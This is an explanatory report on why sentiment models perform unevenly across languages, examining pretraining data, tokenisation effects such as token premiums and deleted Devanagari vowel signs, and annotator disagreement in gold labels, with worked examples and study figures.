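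- **Grammar.** Joshi and colleagues counted 549 grammatical categories that occur in poorly resourced languages and not in the better-resourced ones. They suggest that such features make languages harder for a model. In their own four examples, though, Breton has seven such features and an error rate of 83.5% in matching sentences to English, while Kabyle has eight and an error rate of 39.1%.
- **The test itself.** Researchers translate many tests into African languages from English. Adebara and colleagues warn that labels may not carry over, since Yorùbá, for example, has few adjectives and often needs a noun or verb instead. Azime and colleagues blame known faults in the translated test for Yorùbá's low translation score.

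A high correlation between text size and accuracy could therefore come partly from any of these.

### Languages sharing one model

All the languages in a multilingual encoder share a fixed number of parameters. Adding languages at first helps those with little training text, because the model can reuse patterns from related languages. Past some point, there are too few parameters for all the languages, and accuracy falls in each of them. Conneau and colleagues, who built XLM-R, called this the curse of multilinguality.

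Lia and Roy Dipta describe two later studies that disagree about the cause. Blevins and colleagues (2024) trained separate expert models for different languages, and these outperformed a jointly trained model across 16 languages, which suggests that competition between languages does hurt performance. Foroutan and colleagues (2025) argue that limited model capacity magnifies the damage from the noisy text of small languages, and that the number of languages is not itself the problem. If they are right, cleaning the text would help even without reducing the number of languages.

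The Nepali benchmark gives a rough idea of how much worse a sentiment model performs when its encoder is pretrained on many languages instead of one. Baral and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders pretrained on Nepali and four pretrained on many languages. With the better tokeniser setting for each, the Nepali encoders had an average macro-F1 of 0.837 and the multilingual ones 0.827. Scores varied much more within each group, from 0.788 to 0.877 for the Nepali encoders and from 0.771 to 0.867 for the multilingual ones. The best multilingual encoder, IndicBERTv2, focuses on Indian languages and was not significantly worse than NepBERTa. Covering several related languages did it little harm, although the nine encoders also differ in the amount and kind of text they were trained on.

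### Labels borrowed from another language

Most multilingual classifiers learn polarity from English labels. In the simplest kind of classifier, the small added layer multiplies the text's vector x by a set of weights w and adds a constant b:

score = w · x + b

The text counts as positive if the score is above zero. Fine-tuning on English reviews chooses w and b so that this threshold is right for English. Suppose the encoder gives every Japanese text nearly the same vector as its English equivalent, but shifted by a fixed amount d. Every Japanese score then changes by w · d. If w · d is positive, mildly negative Japanese texts are misclassified as positive, while hardly any positive ones are misclassified as negative.

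Scarce training text alone should produce errors in both directions, whereas a shift in a model's scores for one language skews its errors towards one polarity. The direction of the skew depends on the encoder, which may be why IndicBERT favoured the English versions of the Bengali sentences and mDistilBERT favoured the Bengali ones. Real shifts vary from text to text, and differences in how people complain can also move texts across the boundary between positive and negative.

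*A Systematic Study of Performance Disparities in Multilingual Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measures how much accuracy booking systems lose when they are trained on labels from another language. It uses 9,160 conversations in each of four languages, on topics such as restaurant bookings. Native speakers wrote the Arabic, French and Turkish versions to follow the same course as the English ones, so every language had the same amount and kind of labelled data. The task closest to sentiment analysis is intent detection, which assigns a label to a whole message, such as a request to book a restaurant. The table gives accuracy for a larger and a smaller version of XLM-R.

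| Language | Own labels, larger | Own labels, smaller | English labels, larger | English labels, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.2 | 92.0 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Arabic | 92.7 | 92.1 | 82.1 | 65.7 |
| French | 89.2 | 88.6 | 83.9 | 77.0 |
| Turkish | 92.2 | 91.5 | 87.0 | 74.9 |

The larger model scored 5 to 11 points lower when trained on English labels than on labels in the language itself, and the smaller model scored 12 to 26 points lower. With labels in the language itself, the smaller model did almost as well as the larger one. Model size therefore mattered a great deal for transfer between languages but very little once local labels were available.

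### Equal data, unequal results

The same experiment tested whether equal amounts of labelled data would close the gap with English. For intent detection, they nearly did. Arabic was half a point behind English, Turkish one point and French four.

The gaps remained in the harder tasks. In slot labelling, where the model must mark exactly which words give a detail such as the time of a booking, F1 scores were 95.1 in English, 87.1 in Turkish, 78.0 in French and 45.2 in Arabic. Most of the Arabic gap came from how the tokeniser splits words, and scoring by whole tokens raised Arabic to 81.1. In tracking what the customer wanted over a conversation, English scored 57.2 and the other languages between 42.0 and 50.5.

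Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps mainly to bias in the pretrained models, but the French results give reason to doubt this. French is in Joshi's top class of best-resourced languages, yet the models did worse in French than in Turkish on all three tasks. If a shortage of pretraining text were the main cause, the French scores should have been closest to the English ones. Differences between the four sets of conversations, despite their matching content, could explain some of the gaps.

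Pretraining also affects how many labels a developer needs. Hu's team trained models on growing shares of the data and recorded how much each needed to reach 95% of the score it got with all the data. Intent detection needed less than 5% of the training conversations in every language, at most a few hundred. Generating replies needed 40% of the data in English and more than 80% in the other three languages.

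The Nepali benchmark has a learning curve for sentiment itself. These are the macro-F1 scores of its two best encoders.

| Labelled sentences for training | NepBERTa | IndicBERTv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 224 (10%) | 0.833 | 0.481 |
| About 560 (25%) | not given | 0.838 |
| 2,235 (all) | 0.877 | 0.867 |

The two encoders were 35 points apart when trained on 224 sentences and one point apart when trained on all the sentences. A comparison on a small training set can therefore make an encoder look useless for a language when it needs only a few hundred more labels.

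NepBERTa may lead because it has learned more Nepali, or because IndicBERTv2 had too few training updates to learn the task. Baral and colleagues trained in batches of 16 sentences for at most six passes through the data. That gives at most 84 updates with 224 sentences, compared with about 840 with the full set. Training for more passes would show which explanation is right.

Scarcity can also affect a single class within a language. On the five-point scale, the Nepali training set contained only 14 sentences that both annotators had labeled strongly negative. Averaged over the encoders, F1 on that class was between 0 and 0.22, so the models largely missed strongly negative texts even though they handled Nepali well overall.

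### Amount, quality and kind of text

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that is associated with the other. By this measure, the amount of text accounts for about 72% of the variation in GPT-4o's results across the 14 African languages in topic sorting and 41% in translation. These shares probably overstate the effect of the amount of text alone, because languages with more text also tend to have cleaner text and more labelled data.

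The quality of training text seems to add less than its size. Kreutzer and colleagues compared a translation model's scores in 21 languages with the size and quality of similar training data. The scores had a correlation of 0.66 with size and 0.44 with quality. Multiplying size by quality, which gives the expected number of good sentences, raised the correlation to 0.73. Size accounts for 44% of the variation in scores and the product for 53%, a difference that could be chance with so few languages.

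The effect of text type is the hardest to estimate, because the audits of C4 describe what is missing from the corpus but do not retrain a model on a different mixture. The best indication for sentiment is that formal Bengali raised inconsistency by 8% to 57%, depending on the encoder.

A shortage of pretraining text reduces polarity performance more when the developer has no labelled examples in the target language. If results from intent detection carry over, the loss in a language like Turkish is a few points with at least a few hundred labelled examples, and between 5 and 26 points with only English labels. Wolof and Oromo have far less text than Arabic, French or Turkish, so their loss is probably larger, and local labels are also hardest to get in these languages.

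## How tokenisation shapes errors

Developers build a model's tokeniser before pretraining, usually from a sample of text similar to the pretraining data. A language with little text in that sample therefore gets few tokens of its own, and its words are split into small pieces. This splitting could itself cause misreadings, or it could just be another sign that the model has seen little of the language.

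### Byte-pair encoding

Most current LLMs split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. For example, a tiny corpus might contain 16 words: the English words "bad" eight times and "bar" five times, and the Swahili words "mbaya" (bad) twice and "nzuri" (good) once. Each letter starts as a token. BPE counts pairs only within words and recounts them after each join. In this example, the vocabulary has room for three new tokens.

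| Step | Commonest pair | Count | New token | "bad" | "mbaya" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | b, a, d | m, b, a, y, a |
| 1 | b + a | 15 | ba | ba, d | m, ba, y, a |
| 2 | ba + d | 8 | bad | bad | m, ba, y, a |
| 3 | ba + r | 5 | bar | bad | m, ba, y, a |

"Bad" is now one token, but "mbaya" is split into four pieces and "nzuri" is still five single letters. If the vocabulary had room for three more tokens, "mbaya" would also become a single token.

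Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

For the English words it is 13/13, or 1.0. For the Swahili words it is (2 × 4 + 1 × 5)/3, or about 4.3.

Real vocabularies hold 50,000 to 260,000 tokens, and most are built from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that they cover every script. An English letter takes one byte, but a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, takes three, so a tokeniser can split a rare Devanagari word into pieces smaller than a character.

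### Measured differences between languages

Fertility is a poor measure for comparing languages, as Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, warns. Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and some languages pack into one word what English says in three. Researchers therefore often count the tokens in translations of the same sentences:

premium = tokens in the language / tokens in the English version

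Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. With GPT-4's tokeniser, the premium relative to English was 1.6 for Italian, 3.0 for Arabic and 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" was split into nine tokens.

Some of the gap in tokenisation between languages comes from their scripts, not from the amount of text. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained tokenisers on translations of the same text, with one language per script. The gaps between scripts shrank as the vocabulary grew but remained even at 50,000 tokens.

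Newer tokenisers are much more even for large languages. The next table gives premiums that *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured on 2,009 sentences. Sarvam is an Indian company whose models specialise in Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 and V4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Nepali | 4.77 | 2.98 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
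| Bengali | 5.90 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokeniser cut the token premium for Bengali by more than two thirds but slightly increased it for Santali. Sarvam's tokeniser encodes both languages in less than twice the English token count, which shows that a high premium is a design choice.

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured news translations with the tokenisers of models in use this year and found that the median language still takes 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English. With GPT-5's tokeniser, Wolof takes 1.62 times as many and Hindi 1.61. Yet Wolof scored lowest in the comparison by Ojo and colleagues. For a language in Latin script, then, a moderate token ratio is a poor guide to how well a model handles it.

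A faulty pre-tokenisation rule can also break words apart. Before BPE starts, a pre-tokeniser cuts the text into word-like chunks, and BPE never joins tokens across chunks. The rule that GPT-2 introduced treats a word as a run of letters. Nepali is written in Devanagari, where most vowels are signs attached to a consonant. Unicode does not class these signs as letters, so the rule cuts a Nepali word at every vowel sign.

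In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) trained two tokenisers on the same text. The only difference was that one used GPT-2's rule, which splits words at marks such as vowel signs, and the other kept marks inside words. The first produced 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the second 1.58. Raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% changed the number of tokens per word by 1.7% for the first tokeniser and 33.9% for the second, so collecting more Nepali would hardly have helped the first. GPT-4o does not split words at marks, but 63.3% of the 1,345 popular text-generating models that Regmi and colleagues could classify do.

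### Cost, context and misreading

Vendors charge per token, so languages that need more tokens for the same text cost more to process. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a support chatbot running on GPT-4o, with 100,000 chats a month, would cost 56,640 rupees in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia. This is unfair to firms that serve Odia speakers, but it does not make the chatbot misread them. The difference would also be smaller in sentiment labelling, because only the customer's text takes more tokens, not the English instructions or the one-word answer.

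Less text also fits into the model's context window, the maximum input it accepts. ChatGPT's window was 4,096 tokens in 2023, and Ahia and colleagues found that most Telugu and Amharic articles in a summarisation test left no room for even one worked example. Examples improved results in most languages where they fitted, so losing them could cause errors indirectly. The limit hardly matters now for tweets and reviews, since windows of 128,000 tokens are common.

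Encoders can still lose the end of a text, because researchers usually cut their input off at a fixed length. Baral and colleagues set the limit at 128 tokens. The Nepali encoder NepBERTa uses 1.27 tokens per word under one setting and 2.04 under another, so 128 tokens hold about 100 words or about 63. An 80-word review would fit at the lower rate but lose roughly the last 17 words at the higher one, and these may be the words after "but".

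### Deleted vowel signs in Nepali

NepBERTa and two other Nepali encoders come without a tokeniser settings file, so the library that loads them lower-cases text by default. This also strips accents by deleting every mark classed as non-spacing in Unicode. The deletion does little harm in French, where "é" becomes "e", but in Devanagari it removes several vowel signs and the virama, a sign that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel.

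Baral and colleagues illustrate this with a five-word Nepali sentence that calls the country's politics extremely disappointing. The table goes through it word by word, and the symbol ## marks a token that continues a word.

| Word | Meaning | NepBERTa tokens by default | With marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| नेपालको | of Nepal | नपा, ##लको | नेपालको |
| राजनीति | politics | राजनीति | राजनीति |
| अत्यन्तै | extremely | अत, ##यन, ##त | अत्यन्तै |
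| निराशाजनक | disappointing | निराशाजनक | निराशाजनक |
| छ | is | छ | छ |

The word for "disappointing" stays intact because its vowel signs are spacing characters. "Extremely" loses two viramas and a vowel sign and splits into three pieces. A model could probably still get the sentence's polarity right but might misjudge how strong the sentiment is.

Over the whole dataset, the default settings deleted about 44.5% of the combining marks, and only 35 to 37% of words reached the encoders intact. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, rose from 1.20–1.27 to 1.95–2.04. Baral and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder both ways, with three training runs per setting.

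| Encoder | Macro-F1, marks deleted | Macro-F1, marks kept | Change (95% interval) | Hidden tokens guessed, marks deleted | Hidden tokens guessed, marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NepBERTa | 0.793 | 0.877 | +0.084 (0.057 to 0.115) | 20.5% | 51.8% |
| Rajan | 0.739 | 0.788 | +0.049 (0.019 to 0.079) | 5.1% | 17.6% |
| Shushant | 0.817 | 0.721 | −0.095 (−0.131 to −0.063) | 65.0% | 7.1% |

Restoring the marks helped two encoders and badly hurt the third. The last two columns show why. Baral and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in 600 sentences and had each encoder guess them, as in pretraining. An encoder should guess best when the text looks like its pretraining text. NepBERTa guessed far better with the marks, and Shushant guessed far better without them. Shushant's pretraining text had almost certainly lost the marks already, so restoring them gave it words in a form it had not been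 trained on.

This probe needs no sentiment labels and predicted the direction of all three changes. However, it was tested on only three encoders, and the figures for Rajan are unreliable because its published file lacks part of the guessing layer. The effects for NepBERTa and Shushant recurred on two other datasets. On COVID-19 tweets, keeping the marks raised NepBERTa's score by 0.028 and lowered Shushant's by 0.032.

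NepBERTa's pretraining text, labels and test sentences were the same in both conditions, so scarce data cannot explain its 0.084 change. Someone who used the default settings would have concluded that the encoder was weak in Nepali. The number of tokens does not explain the changes either. Keeping the marks lowered Shushant's fertility from 2.02 to 1.26, about as much as NepBERTa's, yet its score fell. The changes depended on whether the encoder had learned the tokens it received.

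### Dialect spelling and mixed languages

A tokeniser may keep "doing" as one token but split "doin" into "do" and "in". In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) tested how much this matters by pretraining small English encoders that differed only in their tokenisers. They evaluated the encoders on four tasks, including sentiment, and on copies of those tasks with simulated typos or dialect grammar, such as African American English and Indian English. The scores below are averages over the four tasks.

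| Vocabulary size | Original texts | With typos | With dialect features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 78.2 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 |

With a 32,000-token vocabulary, typos lowered the score by 13 points and dialect features by only 2. The source of the vocabulary made almost no difference, since the score on the dialect texts was 78.7 with a tokeniser built from tweets and 78.6 with one built from biomedical abstracts, which contain next to no dialect. This is some evidence that the tokeniser does not cause dialect gaps. However, the simulated dialect consists mostly of grammatical changes, as in "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", while real tweets in AAE also have spellings such as "finna" and "talmbout". For those spellings, the typo result may be a better guide than the dialect result.

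Petrov and colleagues found that a tokeniser built for German is further from parity in token counts on Swiss German than on English. An Arabic tokeniser, by contrast, produced about as many tokens for the dialects as for standard Arabic.

Arimbur and colleagues counted tokens in 13,732 posts in Hinglish (Hindi in Latin letters, often mixed with English) and in their English translations. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, Hinglish needed 1.28 times as many tokens as English, compared with 1.57 times for Hindi in Devanagari, partly because Hinglish reuses pieces of English words. With GPT-4's tokeniser, the ratios were 1.36 for Hinglish and 4.78 for Devanagari. The study did not test accuracy, and lower token counts do not mean that models understand Hinglish better, since web datasets can hold very little usable Latin-script text for such languages.

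### Byte-level models and more even vocabularies

One alternative is to read single bytes instead of using a learned vocabulary, as Google's multilingual model ByT5 does. Petrov and colleagues found that its premiums range from 0.87 for Yue Chinese to 3.94 for Shan. This is much more even than GPT-4's tokeniser but still unequal, since Shan characters take three bytes and English letters one. Reading bytes also makes every text longer, including English. The 500-token vocabulary in the English experiment, which is close to this approach, did best of all on typos and worst on ordinary and dialect texts.

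Another option is to change how BPE chooses which pairs to join. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that finds the language with the worst compression at each step and joins that language's most frequent pair. In the toy corpus, it would have started with Swahili. Across 30 languages, this version cut inequality in token counts, measured by the Gini coefficient, from 0.064 to 0.007, where 0 means all languages are equal.

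Foroutan and colleagues trained models of 3 billion parameters, tested them in 22 languages, and found that fairer tokenisation hardly changed accuracy. A variant that uses ordinary BPE for half of the vocabulary scored higher than the ordinary model in 14 languages and lower in 6, but nearly all the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers reasonably present this as a check that fairness did not reduce accuracy, but it is a weak test of whether fairness improves it, because the models were barely better than guessing. In Bengali, the ordinary model scored 24.95% and the fairer one 23.54%, where chance is 25%.

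*Parallel Tokenizers* (Al Kautsar and Koto, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on sentiment. It compares two encoders pretrained from scratch on Wikipedia text in 13 languages, mostly Indonesian and African. One used an ordinary shared tokeniser, and the other used a separate vocabulary for each language, aligned by machine translation so that words with the same meaning share a token. The separate vocabularies reduced average fertility from 1.89 to 1.57. The table gives macro-F1 on the sentiment test NusaX.

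| Share of labelled data | Shared tokeniser | Parallel tokenisers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.09 | 76.16 |
| 50% | 72.47 | 73.52 |
| 10% | 64.76 | 66.16 |
| 1% | 31.54 | 33.83 |

The gain was zero with all the labels and between one and two points with less data. The 2.3 points in the last row are within the variation between runs. Shorter texts may not explain the gain, because the shared meanings could help a classifier transfer what it learns from one language to another.

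A fixed vocabulary size also means that improving a tokeniser for some languages can make it worse for others. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes retraining its tokeniser with more text from the 44 languages where it still trailed GPT-4o's. The retrained version overtook GPT-4o's in 33 of them but fell behind in 8 others, including Greek and Korean. A version with a larger vocabulary of 524,288 tokens beat GPT-4o's in 203 of the 204 languages.

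### Tokenisation or scarce text

Languages with high fertility (many tokens per word) tend to have low accuracy. *The Token Tax* (2025) compares ten models on exam-style questions in five subjects, and accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject. Twelve of the slopes remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and for these, each additional token per word was associated with an accuracy loss of 8 to 18.5 points. The study notes that languages with little training text also have high fertility, so scarce training text must account for some of the slope.

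The experiment with parallel tokenisers suggests that much of the association between fertility and performance is not causal. If the slopes were causal and carried over to sentiment, lowering fertility by about 0.3 should have raised macro-F1 by roughly 2 to 6 points, but with full data it rose by 0.07. This is only a rough comparison because the tasks and models differ, but Regmi and colleagues also found a modest effect. They trained small language models that differed only in their tokenisers. The tokeniser that kept Nepali vowel signs inside words produced a third as many tokens, but its model predicted new Nepali text only 4.43% better, measured in bits per byte.

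Other controlled studies have found mixed results. According to the review in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), one found that fertility and parity did not always predict results, and another that the tokeniser with the fewest tokens did not give better models. A third found that compression did track performance, especially for smaller models and for generating text, neither of which applies when a large model classifies a short review.

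In sentiment analysis, a fragmented vocabulary probably lowers an encoder's score by a point or two when labels are scarce and hardly at all when they are plentiful. Wrong settings can lower it by 8 to 10 points and are easy to check for.

The largest LLMs seem to handle fragmented text well. The tokeniser that Claude Opus 5.5 shares with other current Claude models splits text unusually finely. In Serval's count, it produced about 84,000 tokens for an English corpus that other tokenisers covered in 52,000 to 54,000. Claude Opus 5.5 still had the highest score on the Nepali sentiment test. Outsiders cannot retrain such a model with a different tokeniser, so they cannot tell how much better it would be. Fragmentation is most likely to cause errors in languages like Santali, where even a recent tokeniser produces nearly 14 times as many tokens as for English and the model has also had very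 little text from which to learn what the pieces mean.

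## How labels and annotators shape errors

A benchmark counts a model's answer as an error when it differs from the gold label, which the benchmark's makers treat as correct. If the gold label is wrong or debatable, a model can lose points for a reasonable answer. This risk is greatest in languages where only a few people label the test texts.

### How researchers make a gold label

Researchers begin with written guidelines. For the Setswana tweets, Abdulmumin and colleagues gave annotators a definition and six worked examples for each category, plus rules for hard cases. A factual statement about a bad event counts as neutral, while explicit evaluative language counts as negative. The three annotators, all students of African languages and native speakers of Setswana, practised on 65 tweets in two rounds and discussed their disagreements between rounds. Each then labelled every tweet alone,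 and the gold label was the one that at least two of them chose.

The rule that factual statements are neutral is hard to apply. "The clinic has had no water since Monday" states a fact, but the writer is probably complaining. One annotator may follow the rule literally and choose neutral, while another recognizes the complaint and chooses negative.

### What kappa measures

Two people who label at random will sometimes agree, so the plain percentage of matching labels overstates how well annotators agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

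kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose annotators A and B label the same 100 tweets.

| | B: positive | B: neutral | B: negative | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| A: neutral | 5 | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| A: negative | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total for B | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 30 + 25 = 70 tweets. If each kept the same totals but assigned labels at random, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 36% of all the tweets. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.53. On a common scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", those up to 0.60 are "moderate" and those up to 0.80 are "substantial". *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) cites about 0.6, on a related measure, as typical for trained annotators of social media sentiment.

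Kappas from different studies are often not comparable. The Setswana study used Randolph's version, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. Its annotators had five labels, including "mixed" and "indeterminate", so chance agreement was 20%, and the 70% agreement in the table would give a kappa of 0.63. The study's overall kappa of 0.76 implies that two annotators agreed on about 81% of tweets. But the annotators hardly ever used two of the five labels, and Cohen's formula, which accounts for how often each label was used, would give a kappa of about 0.68.

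### Falling agreement on Setswana tweets

Abdulmumin's team recorded the time of every label, which few dataset builders report. The 3,565 tweets were divided into a practice set and seven batches of 500. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, but the overall figure does not show this decline. The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last annotators' labels for the same tweet.

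| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Implied agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Harder tweets do not seem to explain the decline. Agreement was about the same for short and long tweets, and whether or not the language identifier ranked Setswana first. The annotators' speed made no difference either. The team points to the university calendar, since the fifth batch coincided with end-of-term tests and the seventh took a month. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a fixed window, such as 48 hours, or label together online.

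I would be cautious about labelling together, because 98% agreement is suspiciously high for sentiment. Three people can label the same tweet within a minute 901 times only if they work through the list at the same pace. The software hid their labels from one another but could not stop them talking. If they did talk, their votes were not independent, and kappa would rise without the labels necessarily being more accurate. The time bins also pool all the batches, and the quickest labels came mostly from the early ones, when the annotators had just finished training. Comparing quick and slow tweets within a single batch would help separate the effect of timing from that of fatigue.

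The team also suspects that two annotators slipped into repeating the same label. Their average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. However, tweets in random order with the dataset's overall mix of labels would give runs of about 1.6, and a batch in which 60% of tweets had the same label would give about 1.85, so a change in the tweets could produce the same rise.

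Most label conflicts were between negative and neutral (1,448 pairs, compared with 420 for positive and neutral). Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to indirect and ironic political comments in Setswana, which are often hard to distinguish from statements of fact. The Nepali annotators also disagreed mainly about what counts as neutral.

### When label errors look like model errors

A good model can look less accurate than it is when only a few people annotate the test. The table shows the accuracy researchers would measure on a test with two equally common labels if the annotators make independent mistakes and the model labels 90% of the texts correctly.

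| Share of texts each annotator gets right | Cohen's kappa | Measured accuracy, one annotator | Measured accuracy, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 86% | 89% |
| 85% | 0.49 | 78% | 85% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 70% | 78% |

A model that is equally good in two languages would score 89% in the one with three careful annotators and 70% in the one with a single tired annotator. A benchmark would then show a 19-point gap between the languages. Widely spoken languages have an advantage because it is easier to recruit more annotators for them and replace unreliable ones.

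A majority vote removes only the mistakes that annotators do not share. If three students from one university all read a certain kind of irony as neutral, their kappa would be high, and a model that classified the irony correctly would be marked wrong.

Label noise probably does not explain most of the errors on the Setswana test. GPT-5 matched the gold label on 62.5% of the test tweets. Two native speakers matched each other on about 81% of all tweets, and on 72% of those labelled more than a day apart. GPT-5 was therefore roughly 10 to 18 points behind a native speaker. The smaller gap may be fairer if the annotators conferred on tweets they labelled around the same time.

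Rashid (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, had two experts label 200 English Reddit posts. They agreed on 59% (kappa 0.344) before settling their differences. Gemini 3 Flash then made 52 errors on 150 of the posts, 29 of them on posts that had divided the experts. If the experts disagreed equally often on those 150, the model got about 47% of the disputed posts wrong and 26% of the others. The disputed posts inflate the error rate, but the errors on the other posts show that the model has weaknesses too.

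### Six raters and 100 tweets

Weigle (2026), in *Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment*, compared six human raters with three sentiment tools (TextBlob, VADER and Twitter-roBERTa-base, an encoder trained on tweets) and three LLMs (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick) on 100 tweets. The humans reached only fair agreement with one another. The LLMs agreed substantially with one another and moderately to substantially with the humans, but Twitter-roBERTa-base matched the humans best.

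WS-DL's *A Battle of Opinions* (2025), a blog post about what appears to be an earlier stage of the same study, gives detailed figures that exclude the LLMs. The English tweets mention Site C in Khayelitsha, a South African township, and the project was about residents' sense of safety. The table averages the published kappas for every pair of raters.

| Pairs compared, three labels | Average kappa |
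|---|---|
| Two humans | 0.38 |
| Encoder and a human | 0.53 |
| VADER and a human | 0.30 |
| TextBlob and a human | 0.28 |

The encoder's labels agreed with the raters' labels more than the raters' labels agreed with one another. This may be because the encoder's labels are close to the raters' typical choices, which would also explain its kappa of 0.73 with their majority vote. The higher agreement does not mean that the encoder labels sentiment more accurately than a person does.

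Much of the disagreement among the human raters came from one person. Rater 2 had an average kappa of 0.26 with the other five, who averaged 0.45 among themselves. The gap was small on whether a tweet was positive (0.44 against 0.50) and much larger on whether it was negative (0.24 against 0.52). A careless rater would probably do badly on both questions, so Rater 2 may have had a different idea of what counts as negative, but 100 tweets are weak evidence at most. WS-DL does not say whether any of the raters knew Khayelitsha, which could affect how they read a tweet about crime there.

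### Is disagreement noise or a real difference?

Rater 2 is a good test of two views about annotator disagreement. One view is that disagreement is noise, which researchers should remove by taking a majority vote or dropping disputed texts. This view is strongest when a text has a right answer and annotators mislabel it because they are tired or careless. For example, an annotator at the end of a long session might label a customer's complaint neutral. Keeping that label as a "perspective" would train a model to repeat the mistake.

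The other view is that people read the same text in really different ways, and that a majority vote erases the smaller group's reading. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites a study of another language task in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of datasets in which people rate or compare AI answers. The analysis found disagreement in over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure annotation error.

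The best evidence that annotators' labels differ by group comes from hate speech. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared labels from several English-speaking countries with labels from randomly formed groups of annotators. Agreement between countries was on average 2.62 standard deviations lower than agreement between random groups. Individual carelessness would affect both comparisons equally, so it cannot explain the gap. However, Americans and Britons agreed with each other more than random groups did.

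Majority voting can discard a community's reading of a text even when all the annotators from that community agree. If two of five annotators speak the dialect of a tweet and the other three misread it in the same way, the misreading becomes the gold label. This is a reason to use ingroup labels, as Dorn and colleagues did for African American English.

To tell which view fits a dataset, researchers need to know whether people would give the same labels again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical model that separates an annotator's own reading of a text from the difficulty of the text, the annotator's general habits and momentary slips. This is much easier when annotators label the same text more than once. If people change their labels when they see the same tweet a month later, the disagreement is largely noise. If they keep them, and others from their community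 choose the same ones, the disagreement probably reflects a real difference. Abdulmumin's team recommends relabelling a small fixed set of tweets at the start of each batch, which would provide this information with little extra labelling.

How texts should be labeled also depends on the model's purpose. A firm looking for complaints wants to know what the writer meant, so one label per text makes sense, but a website predicting how readers will react to a post needs the range of reactions. Suppose three of six readers label a text neutral, two negative and one positive. Researchers can compare that split with a model's probabilities by adding up the absolute differences, a measure called the Manhattan distance. A model that gives neutral a probability of 100% is off by 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.17 = 1.0, while one that gives 50% neutral, 40% negative and 10% positive is off by only about 0.13. Both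 models would be marked correct if they were scored only on choosing the most common label.

### Native speakers and outsiders

If communities read texts differently, it matters who labels them. *BESSTIE* relied on one main annotator for each variety of English. For many languages even one native speaker is hard to find, so *Rethinking Annotation* (2022) tested whether learners could help. Thirty-six learners of English, Korean or Indonesian labelled texts for four tasks, including sentiment, using dictionaries or machine translations. Intermediate and advanced learners gave fairly accurate labels.

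This is encouraging for plain reviews, but I expect learners to struggle more with idioms, which a dictionary may translate too literally. Native speakers of a related dialect can have similar trouble. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) notes that dataset builders commonly assign Arabic texts to annotators regardless of dialect. It cites research in which annotators recognised sarcasm more accurately in their own dialect and judged hate speech in that dialect more leniently.

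All of these comparisons use other readers' labels as the standard. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) instead compared annotators' labels with the emotions that the posts' writers reported. Annotators from the writer's group matched the writer significantly better than outsiders did. But annotators with similar backgrounds can still disagree. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), the three annotators were all women in their mid-twenties with expert training, and their labels still diverged substantially.

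### Star ratings and translated labels

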